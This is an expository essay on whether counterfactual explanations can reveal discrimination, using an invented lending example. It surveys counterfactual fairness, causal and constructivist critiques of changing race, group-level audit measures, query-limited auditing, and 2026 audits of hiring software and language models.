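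The wording of an explanation also affects whether Ana can spot an error in her data. "If your income had been 46 rather than 38" shows her the income the lender has on file, which "With 8 more income you would have been approved" leaves out. Wachter and colleagues included the recorded value in their standard form, and they counted checking data for errors among the main uses of such explanations.

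If Aisha discovered that the ratio was wrong, she still wouldn't know whether the error was systematic. A clerk's typing mistake is a one-off, while a wrong formula could distort every applicant's ratio in the same direction. The explanation she received would be identical in both cases, so she would have to ask the bank how it got the figure.

In all these cases, the useful contrast depends on something the person knows or suspects. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people question the model themselves. Behm could have asked about the personality test and then about his race, instead of being told that a PhD would have got him the job. The number of questions would have to be limited, since enough answers could expose the model or other people's data. People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with the test. Huang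 and Grote suggest that case workers could help people choose their questions, and they accept that this would make counterfactual explanations much more expensive than their supporters had hoped.

### What people notice

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether people recognise unfairness when an explanation contains evidence of it. They recruited more than 160 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also trained two versions of their own simple model on the Broward County, Florida, data associated with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. One version learned from the raw data and the other from data they had processed to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

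Participants saw one of four styles of explanation. Two were global and described either the influence of each feature or the outcomes for demographic groups. The other two were local and either compared the defendant with similar cases or listed changes that would alter the prediction. Those listed changes could include a change to the defendant's race.

The raw model gave race the same weight for everyone, and a weight of 0.177 raises the predicted odds of reoffending by about 19 per cent. Yet Dodge and colleagues found only 23 cases in which changing the defendant's race alone changed the prediction, all of them very near the decision boundary. For everyone else, as for Cleo, the model counted race, but a true explanation of how to change the prediction would not have named race alone. The researchers deliberately overrepresented the 23 cases among those they showed participants, so a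 typical defendant would have been much less likely to receive such clear evidence.

According to the summary of the results by Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the local explanations made it easier to notice unequal treatment in particular cases, while the global ones made people more confident that they understood the model and more inclined to think it fair. Participants' reactions also depended on their existing views, such as whether they thought it fair to use race at all.

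Goyal and colleagues then compared a protected attribute with a proxy. Their participants read profiles from a lending website and predicted, with help from an AI prediction, whether each applicant would repay on time. The researchers added either the applicant's gender or their university, sometimes a women's college, to the profiles. They trained the model to be biased against women or against graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how strongly each feature had pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late".

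Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men. The researchers then told participants that the model favoured one group, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Afterwards, all participants saw ten more applicants.

The charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts agreed more often with the model's biased predictions, even when they recognised the bias, so their own decisions became less fair. For the university model, people became more aware of the unfairness when the researchers disclosed the bias and also explained its link to women's colleges or showed the charts. They then predicted on-time repayment more often for the disadvantaged group.

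This is discouraging for anyone who relies on the district contrast. Ana could learn that her address cost her the loan without realising that most people in district 1 belong to one ethnic group. Goyal and colleagues' participants lacked information about groups, which an explanation of one decision does not normally contain. But Ana would have a strong motive to look for faults because she would be reading about her own refusal, whereas the participants were judging strangers. The results apply more directly to a bank employee who reviews the model's decisions.

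Two other experiments that Goyal and colleagues describe suggest that such a reviewer could make decisions less fair. Schoeffer and colleagues found that highlighting protected features made people consider a system less fair and override it more often, even when overriding it made the outcomes less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and that people kept doing so after losing access to the model and its explanations.

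Explanations that compare the outcome with what the reader expected might work better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 628 people, who had to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's suggestion, Pilates. The contrastive one began with the choice that many people would make, resistance training, and explained only why Pilates was better for flexibility. A separate model, trained on other people's answers, predicted this choice.

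Participants took a test without AI before and after doing 14 tasks. Those who received contrastive explanations with a predicted foil improved more than those who received ordinary explanations, and were no less accurate while using the AI. A randomly chosen foil seemed to help less, though the difference was only marginally significant. Other groups worked without AI or made their own choice before seeing the AI's.

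The experiment supports the idea that an explanation is more useful when it addresses the reader's actual foil, which for Ana may be Ben's approval. But Buçinca and colleagues measured how well people learned to choose exercises, not whether they noticed unfairness. Their AI was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and whenever it was wrong, the contrastive explanation gave reasons for choosing one wrong exercise over another. Someone who learns easily from such explanations could just as easily pick up a biased lender's preferences.

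## Can we say what would have happened had the person been of another race or sex?

Suppose two ethnic groups live in Ana's city. Ana belongs to group B, 80 per cent of whom live in district 1, compared with 20 per cent of group A. If she suspects discrimination, she will want to know whether the lender would have approved her if she had belonged to group A.

The simplest test is to change the protected attribute in Ana's data, leave everything else alone and run the model again. This works on a model that takes race as an input, as the law-grade network of Wachter and colleagues did. But Ana's lender doesn't ask about ethnicity, so there is nothing on her form to change. Her score stays at 22 and the test shows no effect, even though the lender takes 10 points off most people in group B and few people in group A.

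*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, calls this test naive because postcodes, types of work and education often go together with race or sex. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues made a similar objection to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that an algorithm is fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use a protected attribute.

The test can also give a false alarm. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also tend to choose red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. With invented numbers, a driver's liking for red cars might equal their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that group. A member of the group with an aggressiveness of 2 would have a liking of 3.

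An insurer that prices by liking alone treats this driver as a 3 and overcharges them. It passes the test, because it never uses ethnicity. A second insurer subtracts 1 for members of the group and correctly arrives at 2. It fails the test, because if we change the driver's group and keep the liking at 3, its figure rises to 3. (Whether the law would let an insurer make this correction is another matter.)

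### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed changing the attribute and letting the change affect everything that depends on it. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have had the same probability had the person belonged to another group. In symbols, for every possible decision y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute,

P(Ŷₐ = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | x, a)

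Here a is the person's actual group and x is the rest of their data. Ŷₐ is the decision with the group set to a, and Ŷₐ′ is the decision with the group set to a′. The person's real data appear on both sides because we are comparing two versions of the same person.

The calculation needs a structural causal model and uses the three steps that Karimi and colleagues used for recourse. For Ana, we assume that a person's group affects where they live but not their income or debt. We combine everything else that affects where they live into a background factor U, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A member of group B lives in district 1 if their U is below 0.8, and a member of group A lives there if their U is below 0.2.

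1. **Infer the background factor.** Ana belongs to group B and lives in district 1, so her U is somewhere between 0 and 0.8.
2. **Change the attribute.** We put her in group A and keep her U the same.
3. **Recompute.** She would now live in district 1 only if her U were below 0.2, which covers a quarter of the range. Otherwise she would live in district 0, score 32 and get the loan.

Her probability of approval would therefore have been 0.75. In reality the lender was certain to refuse her, so it did not treat her fairly by this definition.

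Now suppose that members of group A live in district 1 if their U is above 0.8. This could happen if people with a high U like having neighbours from the other group. As before, 20 per cent of group A live in district 1. But Ana's U is below 0.8, so as a member of group A she would certainly have lived in district 0, and her probability of approval would have been 1.

The two models predict the same addresses for both groups, so we couldn't learn which is right by surveying the city. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves that nobody can compute the quantities behind counterfactual fairness from observational data alone, even with a complete and correct diagram of what affects what.

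The data can still narrow the answer. The method in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) sorts people by how they would respond to a cause. In Ana's city there are four possible types: people who would live in district 1 whichever group they belonged to, those who would live there in neither case, those who would live there only as members of B, and those who would live there only as members of A. The first type can make up at most 20 per cent of people, because only 20 per cent of group A live in district 1. Of the 80 per cent of group B who live there, at least 60 percentage points would have lived elsewhere as members of A. Ana's probability of approval must then lie between 60/80 and 1, and the two models above give the ends of this range. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) extends this approach to various fairness measures.

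For Ana, the range is good enough because every value in it counts against the lender. But if half of each group lived in district 1, the range would run from 0, where nobody's address depends on their group, to 1, where everybody's does. In the second case, half the people would lose points if they belonged to B, and the other half would lose points if they belonged to A. The average effect of group membership would be zero in both cases, which is why Kusner and colleagues reject tests based only on averages.

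To judge a model as a whole, researchers can count how many decisions would change if people belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes one such measure, the share of refusals that would become approvals. Among members of group B with Ana's income and debt, that share would be 75 per cent under the first model of the city and 100 per cent under the second. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that nobody can apply such measures directly when demographic data are incomplete, and Ana's lender has no demographic data.

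### Permitted and forbidden paths

So far we have assumed that a person's group doesn't affect their income. Suppose instead that employers discriminate against group B, and that Ana, who earns 38, would have earned 46 in group A. The stricter lender, which ignores addresses and approves scores of 40 or more, gave her a score of 32. In group A she would have scored 40 and got the loan. By Kusner and colleagues' definition, that lender was unfair to her too, although it looked only at her income and debt.

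They accept that even a perfect prediction of who will default is an unfair basis for lending if discrimination at work makes some people more likely to default. The safest inputs are those the protected attribute does not affect, but they admit there may be few or none.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its approach by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. It assumes that race and sex affect both earlier grades and entrance test scores, so its predictions can't use either directly. One version predicts each student's earlier grades and test score from race and sex alone, then uses only the differences between the actual and predicted values. This judges students roughly by how far they are above or below their group's average, and it treats the whole difference between group averages as an effect of race and sex. Its prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873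 for a model that used race, sex, earlier grades and test scores. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but its predictions still changed when the researchers changed students' race in their causal model. This check assumes that the causal model is correct.

Many people would say that a lender may consider income even if discrimination has affected it. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness allow for this view. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines them as requiring someone to list the unfair paths from the protected attribute to the decision. Changing the attribute must not affect the decision through those paths. Suppose we permit the path through income and forbid the one through district. We then keep Ana's income at 38 when we change her group. The stricter lender passes this test because it still refuses her. Her own lender fails because it would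 have approved her with a probability of at least 0.75.

This gives the verdict that many people would want, but only because we chose the paths to get it. It also requires at least as much causal knowledge as before. The data may not determine the effect along a chosen path. *PC-Fairness* (2019) deals with such cases by sorting people into types in the same way.

### Is race something that can be changed?

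The causal approach has a legal precedent. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, cited an American court on employment discrimination. The court's central question was whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee of another race the same way.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong question. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up to find out how New York treats white people. Statisticians already objected on technical grounds to treating race as a cause, because nobody can assign it to a person in an experiment. Race also comes before nearly everything else about a person. Murphy's education, speech and humour developed while he lived as a Black man, so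 it is unclear what a white Eddie Murphy would be like.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the deeper problem is the question's assumption about what race is. On the constructivist view, which she says most academics and judges profess to hold, racial categories came from slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social practices. If race were only a skin colour or a type of name, we could change it without changing anything else about a person. But then it would be hard to say why deciding by race is a special kind of wrong, worse than deciding by the shape of someone's ears.

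Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct this argument at causal diagrams. In a well-known example, Berkeley's graduate programmes in the 1970s admitted 44 per cent of male applicants but only 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to more competitive departments. Pearl draws a direct arrow from sex to admission, which he treats as discrimination, and another path that runs through the choice of department.

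Such a diagram assumes modularity, meaning that we can change one causal link and leave the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to drawing an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Going to Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category would have changed. They think the expectation that mathematics is for men is similarly part of what sex means in our society. If so, we can't hold a person's choice of department fixed, change their sex and assume we have isolated the effect of sex.

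They acknowledge that individuals vary and that plenty of Catholics skip Mass. An admissions office also deals with individuals, so one could reply that it doesn't matter whether the category would survive a change in everybody's behaviour. This reply has some force when we change one item on one form, but much less when we ask how Ana's whole life would have gone. If living in district 1 is part of what it means to belong to group B in her city, there may be no fact about where she would have lived as a member of A "with the same U".

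Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would make it possible to change a person's race. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If races are products of history and power, changing one person's race means changing much more than one variable. If race were a biological trait, it would be easy to switch, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider that view scientifically outdated.

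Kasirzadeh and Smart also raise a problem about similarity. To judge whether a university would have admitted an applicant called Nora had she not been Latina, someone has to decide which imagined Nora is similar enough to the real one, for instance whether she must have gone to the same school. They want designers who make these comparisons to state which conception of race they used, whom they consulted about it, what they held fixed and why. They do not call for a ban on the comparisons.

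### Changing what the decision-maker sees

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and they treat "changing race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, each possibly feasible on its own. One of these is changing the race that a decision-maker perceives. Experimenters do this when they send pairs of job applications that differ only in whether the name sounds Black or white.

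The statisticians Greiner and Rubin worked out this idea in 2011. In their version, the subject of the experiment is the employer, who sees a candidate as belonging to one race or another. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that this answers the technical objection, because an experimenter can change a name and the candidate's qualifications are already settled when the employer reads it. But this approach does not hold the employer responsible for how race affected those qualifications beforehand, and she thinks it again reduces race to its outward signs.

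*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives a better defence of these experiments. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and the names affected who got called back. A name matters here only because employers take it as a signal of race. We can therefore learn whether they discriminate without asking how the candidate would have turned out after a lifetime as someone of another race. Weinberger adds that this reasoning is compatible with race being a social construction.

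Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that a name can signal several things at once. They cite studies in which names associated with Black Americans also led people to form beliefs about a person's wealth or criminal record. In a hiring experiment, every résumé could state that the candidate has no criminal record, but the experiment would then no longer detect employers who reject Black candidates because they assume those candidates have one. Whether to hold that belief fixed depends on what we count as discrimination, which we can't determine statistically. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still think people can test for discrimination, provided they defend such choices openly.

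A language model that reads résumés can respond to a name, so experimenters can test it much as they test an employer. The attribute-change test still fails in my invented city, because the lender's program reads only income, debt and district, and there is no perceived ethnicity to change. Weinberger mentions redlining, in which lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods, as a harder case that the analysis of signals does not cover.

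### Contrastive fairness

Comparing Ana with a real person also avoids having to imagine a different Ana. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* matches people from different groups who have similar finances, but does not claim that the match shows what would have happened to either of them had they belonged to the other group. If Ben belongs to group A, he would be a suitable match for Ana.

Chakraborti, Patra and Noble (2019), in *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning*, asked when a difference between two such decisions is fair. They turned Van Bouwel and Weber's three types of contrast into questions about fairness: whether it is fair to give a person one decision rather than another, to give two people different decisions, or to change a decision about the same person over time. They also have in mind cases in which an algorithm chooses one group of people over another. For two people, they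 set these conditions:

- The decision is counterfactually fair to each of them.
- Each person received the decision that the model rated as more probable for them.
- This would still be true if either person had the other's protected attributes.

The difference between Ana and Ben fails the first condition, since Ana would probably have got the loan as a member of group A.

The third condition adds nothing to the other two. If changing someone's protected attributes never changes the probabilities, the more probable decision stays the same. The definition therefore requires only counterfactual fairness and a model whose decisions follow its ratings, and it has all the difficulties of imagining Ana as a member of A.

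A further condition does compare two people. Suppose two employees want to work in a company's London office and an algorithm sends only one of them there. Chakraborti and colleagues say the company should show that the algorithm rated London as more probable for that employee than for the other by a sufficient margin, whichever of the two employees' protected attributes it gives them. This at least addresses the question the other employee is likely to ask. But Chakraborti and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be, or whether the qualities that produced it are relevant to the job.

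The experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues (2020) doesn't show that their method works better. They report an "accuracy" of 0.937 on the law-student data, compared with 0.918 for counterfactual fairness. But their figures for the older methods are identical to those Kusner and colleagues reported as errors, for which lower is better.

### Proxies and combinations

Direct discrimination occurs when a decision depends on the protected attribute itself, or on the decision-maker's perception of it. The attribute-change test and the paired résumés test for it. In proxy discrimination, the decision depends on something else that helps predict the attribute, such as Ana's address. If the two groups are the same size, 80 per cent of the people in district 1 belong to group B.

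Income may carry information about ethnicity too, but few people would forbid lenders to use it. Hu (2022), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. She argues that a constructivist theory gives a better answer than separating the causal effects of race, which can't settle the question. In Ana's case, under such a theory, where people live might be part of what makes group B a group, so that a penalty for the district is a penalty for belonging to B.

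But low pay might also be part of what makes up the group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recognise that describing what makes up a group is only a first step towards a moral argument about how to treat its members. Anyone using the path-specific approach needs the same argument to decide which paths to forbid. In Ana's case the argument is fairly easy if people in district 1 repay as reliably as similar people elsewhere, because the deduction then penalises mainly group B without improving the lender's predictions. She can make this complaint without saying what her life would have been like as a member of group A.

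Huang and Grote describe intersectional discrimination as a distinct form of discrimination that arises from the way attributes interact, and they trace the idea to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 work. Changing one attribute at a time can miss it, but counterfactual fairness covers it in principle, because its definition allows the protected attribute to be a set, such as race and sex together.

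Even when a decision reverses only if both race and sex are changed, the two may not interact in the model. The woman in the previous section, who was 8 points short, was scored by a model that added 5 points for being white and 5 for being a man. A different model might add 10 points for white men and nothing for anyone else. Under either model, she would need both changes to get the interview. Testing a similar woman who is only 4 points short would tell the models apart, because either change would get her the interview under the first model, but she would still need both under the second.

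## Can many explanations taken together reveal systematic bias?

An auditor who can run the lender's program on every application can work out how far each refused applicant was from approval and compare those distances between the two groups. This comparison takes the applicants as they are, so the auditor doesn't need to know what Ana's life would have been like in group A.

Suppose that 150 people from each group apply. As before, 20 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B live in district 1. Income minus half of debt, which is the score before any deduction, is 28, 32 or 44. Each figure is equally common in both groups, wherever people live. (Ana and Ben have 32, and Cleo has 28.)

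| Score before deduction | District | Decision | Extra income needed | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | refused | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 32 | 0 | approved | none | 40 | 10 |
| 44 | 0 | approved | none | 40 | 10 |
| 28 | 1 | refused | 12 | 10 | 40 |
| 32 | 1 | refused | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| 44 | 1 | approved | none | 10 | 40 |

The lender approves 90 members of group A (60 per cent) and 60 members of group B (40 per cent). The 60 refused members of A need a total of 40 × 2 + 10 × 12 + 10 × 8 = 280 more income, an average of 4.7 each. The 90 refused members of B need a total of 10 × 2 + 40 × 12 + 40 × 8 = 820 more, an average of 9.1 each.

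The deduction changes approval rates only where it pushes someone below the threshold, so they don't reflect its effect on Cleo, whom the lender would refuse in either district. If the three figures were 24, 28 and 44, the deduction would never decide an application, and the lender would approve exactly a third of each group. But refused members of A would need 6 more in income on average, while refused members of B would need 12.

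### Average distance to approval

In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) called this second measure burden. A group's burden is the average distance between its refused members and their nearest counterfactuals. Their program finds the counterfactuals by generating random applications that would get the other decision, keeping the closest, and repeatedly altering and recombining them. They tried it on the Adult dataset, 1994 US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Burden was higher for Black people and for people whose recorded race was "Other" than for the remaining groups.

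An average over refused people can also be higher for the group that the lender favours. Suppose the figures are 24, 32 and 44, and the lender deducts only 3 points for district 1. It still approves 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, but the burden is 5.7 for A and 5.1 for B. The deduction has pushed many members of B just below the threshold, and because each needs an income only 1 higher, they lower their group's average. *FaiR-N* (2020) avoids this by counting approved people as having zero burden, which gives 2.3 for A and 3.1 for B. If every refusal counted as 1, whatever the distance, the same measure would equal each group's refusal rate.

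None of these figures depends on whether the lender was right to refuse anyone. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) counts only qualified people. It calculates a group's social burden by multiplying the share of its qualified people who are wrongly refused by the average change they would need to be accepted. In the original example, suppose everyone with at least 30 points before the deduction would repay. Each group then has 100 qualified applicants. The lender wrongly refuses 10 of them in A and 40 in B, all of whom need 8 more income, so the social burden is 0.8 for A and 3.2 for B. This measure comes closest to measuring systematic error, but the auditor has to know which refused applicants would have repaid, and a lender seldom finds that out.

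Burden also depends on how the search measures distance. Ana's lender counts a move to another district as 10 in income, so letting the search change districts leaves the averages at 4.7 for A and 9.1 for B. If a move counted as 1, both averages would be 2. If it counted as 0, the averages would be 1.7 for A and 1.1 for B, and B would appear better off even though it loses most from the deduction.

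### Which features recur in each group

A gap in burden doesn't show what caused it. Refused members of group B might be further from approval because of the deduction or because they earn less. In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) look at the content of the explanations instead of the distances. For each refused person, their method changes one feature at a time, trying up to ten common values for a categorical feature and a spread of values for a numerical one. For each feature, it then calculates the share of refused people in each group whose decision could be reversed by changing that feature alone, and subtracts one group's share from the other's.

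At Ana's lender, a change of district alone would reverse the refusal for 10 of the 60 refused applicants in group A (16.7 per cent) and 40 of the 90 in group B (44.4 per cent), a difference of 27.8 percentage points. A large enough rise in income would reverse every refusal, so income shows no difference between the groups. The method therefore points to district, even though the program has no information about ethnicity.

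Goethals and colleagues illustrate their method with ten pupils and a model that predicts failure for anyone who went to School 2 or has a low IQ. It predicts that two of the five boys will pass but only one of the five girls. Changing schools would reverse the prediction for all four girls predicted to fail, but for only one of the three boys. Hobbies correlate more strongly with sex than school does, but the model ignores hobbies, so they appear in none of the explanations. A purely statistical search for variables that could account for the gap would identify hobbies as a complete explanation. Counterfactuals avoid that mistake because they come from running the model.

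In data on young offenders in Catalonia, the method singled out national group. A model with access to foreign status gave locals favourable predictions 17.5 percentage points more often than foreigners. Removing foreign status reduced the gap to 11.9 points, and also removing national group reduced it to 1.0, while accuracy fell only from 72.0 to 70.8 per cent. On the Adult data, marital status stood out in women's explanations, but removing it narrowed the gap between men and women only from 17.1 to 16.8 points, presumably because other features carried much the same information.

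The method misses the deduction if the three figures are 24, 28 and 44, because a change of district alone would then help no one. Goethals and colleagues found a related problem in the COMPAS data on defendants. Every feature appeared more often in the explanations of people who were not African American, because those of them with unfavourable predictions were closer to the decision boundary, so a single change was more often enough to alter the prediction. The researchers left out the German credit data because each group had too few people with bad outcomes to support a conclusion.

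### Rules for subgroups

Auditors can also summarise many explanations as rules. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, developed a method called AReS that produces rules at two levels. The outer rule describes a subgroup, and the inner rules give the changes that would reverse its members' decisions. If all the lender's applicants owed 12, for example, a summary could read:

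- In district 0, if income is 34, raise it to 36.
- In district 1, if income is 34 or 38, raise it to 46.

An auditor who saw these two lines would notice the difference of 10 immediately.

AReS first collects combinations of features that occur often in the data, then chooses a small set of rules that covers many refused people, provides advice that works, and keeps the required changes easy. These aims conflict, and the advice can be wrong. On the German credit data, with a model made up of many decision trees, the advice worked for only 39.9 per cent of refused people, though this was still better than the competing methods.

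Rawal and Lakkaraju tested whether people could spot a planted racial bias. Of those who saw the AReS rules, 90 per cent detected it, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw averages of individual explanations. But only 21 people took part, and the biased model was a set of two-level rules, the form that AReS produces. In a follow-up with 36 people, 88.9 per cent of those who saw AReS rules detected bias in a neural network, compared with 44.4 per cent of those who saw averages. For logistic regression, a simpler model, the detection rate was 88.9 per cent with both methods. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can hide bias against small subgroups or show bias that doesn't exist, and they recommend using it to decide where to look further.

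Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, object to relying on average burden at all. In their example, a company's software refuses promotion to five employees of each of two races. The effort needed to reverse the decision averages 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, but the difference is due to one employee in the second group whose effort is 6. If nobody can realistically manage an effort above 2, 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second can reach promotion, so the first group is the disadvantaged one.

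Their method, FACTS, asks what the same change would do for two groups of otherwise similar people. It works in three steps:

1. Find combinations of features that are common among refused people in both protected groups, such as full-time clerical workers who are married. Collect possible changes from the people who were approved.
2. Apply each change to everyone in the subgroup and record how many men and how many women it would help.
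3. Score the difference under several definitions of fairness, and rank the subgroups under each.

Some of the definitions do not require measuring how hard a change is to make. One counts the changes that would each work for at least, say, 70 per cent of the men, and compares that with the same count for the women. This avoids having to decide whether moving house is harder than earning more, although someone still has to choose the percentage.

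The choice of fairness definition can determine the result. One subgroup in the Adult data was white people in their forties who had never married and did not live in a family. Changing their marital and family status to married would have given 70.49 per cent of the women a favourable prediction. No change reached 70 per cent for the men, so the method gave this subgroup an infinite unfairness score and ranked it first. When Kavouras and colleagues instead compared the shares of men and women who could obtain a favourable prediction at all, the gap was 11 percentage points and the subgroup ranked 2,950th, and under some other definitions it was fair.

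The subgroup contained only 1.34 per cent of the men and 1.47 per cent of the women with unfavourable predictions. The women's figure fits 43 successes out of 61, and if that is the count, one fewer would have put them below 70 per cent too. Anyone who ranks thousands of subgroups this small will find some striking differences by chance, so an auditor should test the top results on new data. Merging the subgroups would make the numbers steadier but could hide a real problem. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) measures both whole groups and subgroups, and allows only changes that are feasible in practice.

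### How many questions an auditor needs to ask

So far the auditor could run the model as often as necessary, but a company might limit the number of queries. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how much explanations help in that case. The company keeps its model secret but answers each query with a decision and an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether a particular feature, such as a postcode, can ever change a decision when everything else stays the same.

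Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If a share ε of all such pairs get different decisions, and the auditor accepts a risk δ of finding none of them, the number of pairs needed is proportional to (1/ε) × log(1/δ). At Ana's lender, the district changes the decision for a third of the applicants in the first table, so 8 pairs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting its effect. If the district changed only one decision in a hundred, the auditor would need 299 pairs for the same chance.

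Yadav and colleagues proved that a single query returning a counterfactual explanation is enough to check whether a linear model, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, uses a given feature. The explanation has to be the exact nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at right angles, so it changes each feature in proportion to its weight and leaves features with zero weight unchanged.

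The lender's model is linear if we record district as 1 or 0. Ana's nearest counterfactual by this measure has 0.08 more income, 0.04 less debt and a district of 0.21 instead of 1. This shows the auditor that district affects the decision, and the proportions of the three changes reveal the relative weights in the formula. Cleo's application would work just as well. The counterfactual is useless as advice, because nobody can be partly in a district. The explanation that Ana actually receives, "8 more income", is useless for this audit because it changes only one feature.

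Explanations other than counterfactuals save fewer queries. Anchors, which describe conditions that keep a decision the same, may reveal nothing beyond the decision in the worst case. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of tests the tree applied to each case. With these paths, the auditor needed an average of 11 queries to find out whether a tree trained on the Adult dataset used sex, compared with 248 for random pairs. For a deeper tree trained on credit card defaults, the auditor needed 54 queries, compared with 905.

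These results concern whether a model uses a feature, which is only part of an audit for discrimination. The lender's model also uses income, and no query about the district can show that most of the district's residents belong to group B.

### Explanations chosen by the audited party

Yadav and colleagues also assume that the company answers truthfully. If it used a different, harmless model to answer every query, the auditor couldn't tell, so Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the real model. If only the explanations were false, the auditor could submit each counterfactual to check that it changed the decision, then search for a closer one, though that search is very hard for some kinds of model.

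But a company can hide bias without lying. Ana's lender could truthfully write to all 150 refused applicants in the first table, "With 12 more income you would have been approved." An auditor who worked only from the letters would find a burden of 12 in both groups and no mention of districts, even though many applicants needed much less. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this kind of explanation hacking can leave an auditor with nothing to contest.

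The auditor therefore needs to choose the comparisons, or at least set the rule for choosing them in advance. For this reason, Goethals and colleagues designed their search to try every feature, even though this meant it could change only one at a time. Collecting more letters from the lender would not help, because the same choice of comparisons would have shaped all of them.

### Audits of hiring software in 2026

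In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposed auditing hiring decisions one at a time. The method replaces a candidate's protected attributes and close proxies with values meant to represent the privileged group, then reruns the scoring program. The audit flags any decision that changes and counts a rejected candidate as harmed if they would have advanced with the replaced values.

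Barach had no access to real hiring software, so trained simple models on the Adult and COMPAS datasets instead. On Adult, "advancing" meant having a predicted income above $50,000. The audit flagged 8.0 per cent of 14,653 decisions, but only 0.9 per cent were harmed candidates. The rest had advanced but would not have with the replacement values, which is strange if those values represent privilege.

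Ranking decisions by how far the score moved gave a detection score of 0.963, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged decision ranks above a randomly chosen unflagged one. Guessing would give 0.5, and ranking by group membership gave 0.672. Reviewing the top 5 per cent of decisions ranked by score movement found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent when decisions were ranked by group membership.

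The rescoring that produces the ranking also defines which decisions count as flagged and harmed, so these results are less impressive than they look. Once the auditor has rescored everyone, the auditor already knows which decisions these are. A list of rejected candidates who would have advanced would contain all the harmed ones and take up 0.9 per cent of the decisions, whereas reviewers using Barach's ranking would have to read 54 per cent of the decisions to find 90 per cent of the harmed candidates.

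The explanations were also incomplete. In one case, the score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the replacement, but the listed effects of sex, age and race, which came from a simplified copy of the model, added up to only 21.5 of the 38 points. When Barach reversed all the flagged decisions, women's rate of advancing rose from 8 to 45 per cent of men's. It didn't reach parity because education and working hours, which the audit treated as merit, also differ between the sexes.

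Other audits change signals in a résumé and look for a pattern across many pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models with profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, or about 21 extra callbacks per 1,000 candidates. That difference is too small to establish from a single pair. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

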